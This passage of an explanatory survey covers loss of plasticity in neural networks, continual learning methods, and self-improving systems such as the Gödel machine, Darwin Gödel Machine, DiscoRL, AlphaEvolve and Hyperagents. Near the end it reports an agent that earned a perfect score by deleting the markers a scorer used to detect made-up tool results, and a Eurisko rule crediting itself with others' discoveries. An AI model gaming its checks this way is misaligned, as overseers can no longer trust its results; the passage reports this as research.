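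Networks classified up to 88 per cent of the test images correctly on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden units and so cannot form its own features, and some did worse. The researchers also used a standard algorithm to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk. It improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps it failed on every attempt, although the task had not changed.

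In these networks, many units had become dormant, producing almost no output, and others had become too similar to one another. Random starting weights give a network a variety of units to build on, but gradient descent gradually uses up this variety without restoring it.

The proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing the least useful units. At each step it updates a score *u* for every hidden unit:

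*u* ← 0.99*u* + 0.01 |*h*| Σ|*w*|

Here *h* is the unit's output and the *w*s are the weights on its outgoing connections. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3. With an output of 0.01 it would contribute only 0.006 and would soon be a candidate for replacement. The algorithm gives the unit with the lowest score new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the change does not disturb the rest of the network. It then protects the new unit from replacement for a while so that it has time to become useful. In one experiment, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

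In that experiment, a network learned to recognise 100 classes of image, adding five at a time. By the end, ordinary training left it 5 per cent less accurate than a network that had started afresh on all 100. Continual backpropagation eliminated this gap in accuracy.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that sustained learning needs a source of randomness, but their results are a little less clear-cut. A simple penalty on large weights, with no added randomness, also let a network keep improving for at least 5,000 image tasks. The penalty worked less well for the robot, whose weights became too small for it to settle on good behaviour.

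Gradient descent and continual backpropagation are both fixed algorithms, but in these tests networks trained with gradient descent gradually lost the ability to learn, while those trained with continual backpropagation kept it. Whether a learner loses this ability therefore depends on what its rules are, not on whether they change.

Larger networks lose plasticity more slowly. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each before the next. After each cycle they copied the model and measured how quickly the copy learned Vietnamese. Every model eventually got slower at it, though the effect was fairly small. The number of language blocks before the decline began was about

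*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.83,

where *P* is the number of weights. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens. For a trillion weights it gives about 540 trillion, more than leading models are likely to see in training, but this stretches the formula to models 3,000 times larger than any it was fitted to. Smaller models also declined when the researchers mixed the eight languages together from the start, so sudden changes of task are not the only cause.

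### Can a frozen model be generally intelligent?

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements with practice, not because of raw intelligence. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel asked readers to imagine instead that a student must leave after one mistake and the next student gets only written notes about what went wrong. He thought no set of notes would let a beginner play well at the first attempt.

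Ilya Sutskever, who imagines a superintelligence as an eager learner, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Patel (2025) then noted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that laboratories were paying for special training environments to teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets. He argued that this would be a waste of effort if the laboratories were close to building a humanlike learner, which could pick up these skills at work.

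Others thought that existing methods would be enough. Nathan Lambert, a researcher quoted in Transformer's early 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn*, expected that scaling up systems would give "something indistinguishable from how humans do it". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz argued that models could transform the world without continual learning. That may well be true, but his claim concerns the models' effects, not whether they are generally intelligent.

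The case for long contexts is that a model could keep all its working experience in its context window. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that context lengths had been growing thirtyfold a year. A window of 2 million tokens holds about a hundredth of what Patel estimates a person hears and reads by adulthood, so if windows kept growing thirtyfold a year, they would hold the full amount in less than a year and a half. But Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro already had a window of about 2 million tokens in 2024, and according to Transformer, the longest windows in early 2026 were no bigger.

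A model with frozen weights could in principle still have general intelligence. It can keep adding to a store of notes, much as a computer can load new programs into memory without changing its processor. The harder question is how well the model can use those notes while its weights stay fixed. Some skills, such as playing the saxophone (Patel's example), are difficult to put into words. The model must also find and reread its notes every time it uses a skill, which a practised person doesn't need to do.

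A demanding test would be to isolate a large number of frozen models in a data centre for the equivalent of a century, with only their contexts and notes, and see whether they founded new sciences. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem by sharing written findings came closest to a small version of this test. But OpenAI updated the agents' model partway through, and the agents solved a known problem rather than founding a science.

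### Where a new concept can go

Suppose a model that works in an office discovers how one client's unusual accounts fit together. There are three main places to keep what it has learned:

| Route | Where the concept goes | When the model can use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates during use | The model's weights, or a small set added to them | Within seconds or hours | New learning may damage old |
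| External memory | Notes or files that the model reads | As soon as it saves them | The model must find the right note and understand it |
| Retraining | The weights of the next version | Weeks or months later | It is expensive, and private lessons may never reach the provider |

Of the common ways to update weights, low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, uses the fewest computing resources. It keeps a layer's table of weights fixed and trains two much thinner tables, whose product is added to the original. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights, while two thin tables of width eight have about 65,500 between them. Transformer compares the result to a sticky note in a cookbook, which is good for changing a recipe but not for turning the book into a motorcycle manual. LoRA also does not prevent forgetting. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the model's score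 on older knowledge fell by 71 per cent with LoRA.

Some models help to decide what to train on. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT (2025) had a model read a passage, write out what followed from it and then train on its own text with LoRA. The model later had to answer questions about the passage without seeing it. Training on the passages alone gave 33.5 per cent correct answers, hardly better than no training. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to write text that improved its answers most, which raised the score to 47 per cent. But as the model trained on one passage after another, its answers about the earlier ones became less and less accurate.

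Google has built weight updates into the network itself. Its Titans design of December 2024 adds a small memory network that keeps learning while the main model stays frozen. For each piece of text, the memory predicts a stored value from a key and changes more when its error is larger, so surprising text changes it more than expected text does. HOPE, the model that Behrouz and colleagues built to test nested learning, has several such memories that change at different speeds. It beat ordinary transformers of similar size on a number of benchmarks.

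HOPE had at most 1.3 billion weights, though, and its tests did not show whether it could acquire new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Google was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Behrouz also doubted that the method would be enough.

NVIDIA describes another method, TTT-E2E, which treats the prompt as training data. As the model reads, it keeps adjusting some of its weights to predict the text. This compresses what it reads, so it retains the gist but not every detail. In tests with 3-billion-weight models, TTT-E2E kept gaining from longer contexts much as full attention does, and with 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times as fast as full attention. Full attention is far better at exact recall.

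External memory avoids damage to the weights and already gives measurable gains, as the banking tests in *Learning on the Job* showed. A person can also read, correct or delete a note, which is much harder to do with a change spread over millions of weights.

Developers still rely on retraining to add large amounts of new information to a model. Dohare and colleagues say the usual practice is to discard the old network and train a new one on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a language model. A cheaper option is to keep training the old network on the new data mixed with some of the earlier data. Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, describes tests on protein data collected over a decade, in which several continual-learning methods beat training on each new batch alone. Using information about when the data appeared improved predictions by up to 7 per cent,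 even compared with training on all the data at once.

### What deployed systems do

As of late 2026, most widely used assistants combine external memory with periodic retraining. An assistant that seems to remember its user is normally looking up saved notes. Developers also have safety reasons to keep the weights frozen. Users could teach a model bad behaviour, and the computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that safety tests may no longer be valid once a model changes.

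A few products do learn from use. Javed named two models in the coding tool Cursor: Tab, which suggests the next edit, and Composer. As he understood it, the company collects data from many users and then updates the shared model in one batch. In September 2025 Cursor reported that a version of Tab trained this way made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and that users accepted a 28 per cent larger share of them. The large batches protect the model against forgetting, but one user cannot teach it something private. The start-up Engram is trying to solve this problem by putting the details of a particular job into a model's weights, as its researchers explain in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*.

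No published system yet does everything that Sutton wants. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) list ten desirable properties of an agent that learns throughout one uninterrupted life, including keeping old skills while gaining new ones, working within fixed limits on memory and computing, learning things before any reward depends on them, and planning at several levels. As of October 2026, they knew of no evaluation in which a single agent had shown all ten. Methods that achieve one property often give up another. An agent that replays all its past experience forgets little but needs ever more storage, and an agent that stops updating its weights keeps its old skills but no longer learns.

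## Programs that rewrite their own learning methods

An agent built to Sutton's design would learn throughout its life, but people would still write its learning rule. If that rule is too narrow, one answer is to let the agent change it. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that could rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides which rewrites to make.

### The Gödel machine

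The machine starts with two programs. The problem solver deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for improvements. The machine also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code and whatever its designers know about its surroundings. These axioms also define its utility, the quantity it should maximise, such as its expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime.

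The proof searcher generates proposed rewrites together with proofs about them. The machine carries out a rewrite as soon as it has proved that

utility of rewriting now > utility of keeping the current code.

If the machine keeps its current code, it continues to search, so the value of keeping it already includes any better rewrite the machine might find later. A proof that a rewrite is better than keeping the current code therefore shows that it is also better than waiting for another. The proof also covers the rewrite's effect on all later ones, so the machine needs no second program to improve its improver.

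In Schmidhuber's example, a machine has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to work out the best route, but it may be able to prove that setting off now is better than going hungry. It could then make that small change at once and leave the details for later.

Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, partly because the search for proofs would take too long. The initial searcher tries short programs that generate proofs. If the programming language has *K* instructions, a program of *n* instructions gets *K*^(−*n*) of the running time, so the searcher finds a program that needs *t* steps to produce its proof after about *t* × *K*^*n* steps. With 16 instructions in the language, finding a program of 20 instructions that runs for 1,000 steps would take about 10²⁷ steps, or 38 million years at a trillion steps a second. The machine could replace its searcher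 with a faster one, but it would first have to find a proof that this was worthwhile.

The other difficulty is that most useful changes have no available proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a program that writes code with a language model. Whether the tool helps depends on the model's training, and nobody has axioms to derive the answer from. Engineers constantly adopt changes because they worked in tests, which counts against Schmidhuber's reply that people cannot do much either when no proof exists. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a feasible version of the Gödel machine had to wait for capable language-model agents, and the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests instead of proofs.

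### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves coding agents, each of which consists of a language model with frozen weights and some Python code that tells the model how to work. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
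2. Have the parent examine the records of its own test runs and propose a new feature.
3. Have it edit a copy of its own code to add the feature.
4. Test the new agent on ten coding tasks, then on more if it does well.
5. Add the new agent to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of problems in real software projects, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had learned to view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. The SWE-bench result was comparable to that of the best open-source agent that people had designed, but not to those of the best commercial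 agents. One run took about two weeks.

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. When only the first agent made changes, progress soon tapered off. When the system kept no archive and always built on its latest agent, one bad change made further progress harder. In the main SWE-bench run, the line leading to the best agent included two drops in score, so a system that accepted only immediate improvements would have abandoned that line.

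The improvements also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used during its search, the first agent solved 19 per cent of a larger SWE-bench sample and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred much less well, scoring 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench.

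*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parent agents using a measure based on a whole branch of the family tree, because an agent with a modest score may have excellent descendants. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task.

### A learning rule that people did not write

The Darwin Gödel Machine changes how an agent uses a language model but not how the model learned. DiscoRL, a system from Google DeepMind, changes the learning rule itself. A reinforcement learning rule turns an agent's experience into changes in its weights. People normally write this rule as an equation, but DiscoRL replaces the equation with a neural network called the meta-network (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025).

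Each agent chooses actions and also produces predictions that have no set meaning at first. The meta-network takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and calculates what the agent's outputs should have been. Gradient descent then moves the outputs towards these targets. The targets are useless at first because the meta-network starts with random weights. An outer training process estimates how a small change to each of these weights would have affected the agents' later rewards. It then uses this estimate, called the meta-gradient, to adjust the weights so that the agents earn more reward.

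In the simplest case, the agent has one weight and its learning rule has one adjustable number. The weight *θ* starts at 0, and the reward is −(*θ* − 1)², so the ideal weight is 1. Experience supplies a push of 2 toward 1, and the learning rule multiplies this push by *η*, which starts at 0.1. One update takes *θ* to 0.2, where the reward is −0.64. The meta-gradient is the slope of the reward at that point, 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6, times the push of 2, which gives 3.2. If the outer process has a step size of 0.1, it raises *η* by 0.32 to 0.42. The next agent also starts at 0 but reaches 0.84 in one update, for a reward of about −0.03, because the outer process has improved the learning rule. DiscoRL does this for a whole network of weights, across many agents and updates.

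Oh and colleagues trained a first learning rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two collections of games not used in its training. They then added those collections to the training to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on three other games that were new to both, including the puzzle game Sokoban. They report that the rules matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and that training on more environments produced better rules. Some of the agents' predictions had come to mean something specific, such as that a large reward was coming.

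Disco103 has done less well in independent tests. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) used it to train small networks on six games and compared it with DQN, a standard algorithm that people designed about a decade earlier. Disco103 scored higher than DQN on two Atari games and lower on the other four. Only two of the six games were new to Disco103, and DQN scored higher on both, averaging 188 points to Disco103's 94 in LunarLander. Gaspard trained only five agents per game with each method, and for far less time than DeepMind did in its own Atari tests, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the rule performs at full scale.

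The meta-network's weights stay fixed after training, but the rule can still adapt because it has an internal memory that carries over from one update to the next. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested this memory on Catch, a simple game of catching a falling object. With the memory working, agents learned well from rewards a thousand times smaller or larger than normal. When Luo kept resetting the memory to zero, they no longer learned well from the smaller rewards. Disco103 also seemed to recover faster than DQN when the controls were reversed, but this advantage disappeared when both methods stored the same amount of past experience.

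People still decided what kind of rule the system could find. In a commentary, Lehman (2025) pointed out that the meta-network's design rules out truly different conceptions of reinforcement learning, and that people would need new insights to include them. He also doubted that a series of small improvements would lead to boundless innovation, and suggested that language models might search more creatively by writing new rules as code. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) tries this approach, but keeps the agent's network and optimizer fixed so that any gain must come from the rule.

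At least the training games do not have to come from people. Gaspard trained a new meta-network on sixteen games whose rules came from random neural networks. The resulting learning rule beat its untrained version on all 26 test games, including the six designed by people, but scored below DQN on most of them.

### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes another Google DeepMind system, which searches for better programs of almost any kind. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores each version. AlphaEvolve gives a language model some earlier versions with their scores and prompts it for a change. The system then runs and scores the new version, and stores it for use in later prompts.

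AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The method taught in school takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4 × 4 matrices. Nobody had improved on that for complex numbers in 56 years. The team also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent.

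AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of the Gemini models on which it runs. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve made an important matrix multiplication routine 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. This implies that the routine took up about a twentieth of the training time, so speeding it up could never save more than about 5 per cent. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve also reduced the work of optimising such routines from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve's improved method of scheduling tasks recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources.

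Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve's results improve with the underlying model, so a better Gemini makes AlphaEvolve better in turn. This feedback loop is real but so far weak. It also works only where a computer can score the results, which excludes research that depends on manual experiments.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news article. The assessment drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code, and the share of code changes that agents handled entirely by themselves rose from 7.5 per cent in April to 11.9 per cent in September. People remained essential for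 choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had gone wrong.

The report's main measurement is consistent with some acceleration. After the beginning of April, an index of Gemini's abilities, based on 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points per month, compared with 0.091 before. The increase of about 30 per cent was not statistically significant. Argon was above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

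Even if AI writes most of the code, it may not speed up research much, because coding is only part of the work. A faster routine barely shortened Gemini's training for the same reason. If coding took up 30 per cent of a project and AI made it ten times as fast, the project would still take 73 per cent as long as before.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, sounded more confident a few weeks later. He told the Financial Times in late November that advances in recursive self-improvement were behind the faster pace of new models and their better performance, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). But unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that he did not say how large the effect was.

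The two statements may be compatible, because the report's figures on code ran only to September and the phrase "recursive self-improvement" is broad. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, an article about similar remarks by Kavukcuoglu's colleague Logan Kilpatrick, explains that the phrase need not mean that a model changes its own code or weights. It also covers a model that helps people write code or design experiments for the next model. The report is still the better evidence, because it offers measurements and Kavukcuoglu's remarks do not.

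The same Russian article cites a Gladstone AI report in which specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within three to twelve months.

### The regress argument

If a fixed learning rule limits a system, one can add a second program to improve the rule. But the second program is also fixed and may limit the system too. A third program could improve the second, and so on without end. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument against systems with a fixed improver. It instead combines the part that solves tasks and the part that makes improvements into one program that can edit both parts.

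This removes one fixed layer, but each system still has others:

| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All its software | The hardware |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's tools and ways of working | The language model, the benchmark, the choice of parents and the procedure for proposing changes |
| Hyperagents | The same, plus the procedure for proposing changes | The language model, the tasks and scoring, and the choice of parents |
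| DiscoRL | The learning rule | The design of the meta-network and the outer training process |
| AlphaEvolve | The marked parts of a program | The evaluator and the search loop |

Even a Gödel machine runs on hardware with fixed rules, and Putnam's diagonal argument applies to it as to any other program. If any fixed layer ruled out open-ended progress, rewriting the software would not help. Whether a fixed layer matters in practice depends on what it does.

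The *Hyperagents* experiments tested the layer that proposes changes. In one task, agents had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In another, they wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot, and the score depended on how high the robot raised its body. These are the median scores from five runs, where higher is better:

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
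|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0 | 0.06 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents with an editable improver | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The original Darwin Gödel Machine failed because its fixed procedure for proposing changes was written for coding. It did much better when people adapted the fixed procedure to the new tasks. A version that could edit this procedure itself scored slightly higher still, but the difference was not statistically significant. A fixed procedure was therefore a serious limit only when it was poorly suited to the tasks, at least over 100 rounds. For paper decisions, the scores of zero exaggerate the contrast, because the first agent failed only by giving its answers in the wrong format.

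The editable improver learned something general. Zhang and colleagues took improvers that had developed on these two tasks, froze them and had them produce agents for grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The frozen improvers made substantial progress in 50 rounds, while the original improver typically made none. They had added features such as a lasting memory and a record of which changes had worked. The researchers acknowledge that this result does not establish unlimited or accelerating improvement.

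The other fixed layers limit these systems in different ways. Python can express any computable procedure, so the programming language hardly restricts what an agent can become. The rule for choosing parents mainly affects how long the search takes, because every agent in the archive has some chance of being selected. The language model is a tighter limit because it has to generate and implement the changes.

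The evaluator may be the tightest limit. A system that selects agents by their scores on coding tasks does not select for abilities those tasks don't measure, and once an agent solves them all, the scores cannot guide further progress. But letting the system change its evaluator is risky. In Eurisko, one rule credited itself with other rules' discoveries. A similar problem arose when the Darwin Gödel Machine was used to stop agents from making up the results of tools they had not run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect made-up results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting paradox that the more open-ended a system becomes, the harder it is to ensure that it keeps improving rather than degenerating.

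### Human researchers

People have greatly improved their methods of learning while their genes have hardly changed. A scientist in 1600 had much the same inherited brain as one today, but no calculus, statistical tests, randomised trials or computers. These methods are themselves learned, yet they change how people learn other things. The genes correspond roughly to the frozen language model in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the methods to the Python code that its agents rewrite. In a related comparison, Lehman likens DiscoRL's outer training process to evolution, which slowly produced an animal that learns quickly.

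Human genes impose limits. For example, people can keep only a few things in mind at once, and practice does little to change this. But they got around that limit by writing things down, and later by building computers. An agent can similarly get around some of its model's limits by giving itself a memory or a better editing tool.

The comparison is weaker in two respects. A researcher's brain keeps changing as it learns, but the model's weights stay frozen throughout the search. Researchers also find new questions as they work, whereas a benchmark of coding problems is a fixed list. Astronomers used the telescope to answer old questions, but they also saw moons and spots on the Sun that nobody had thought to ask about. Zhang, Hu and their co-authors suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents, so that a better agent would also face new things to learn.
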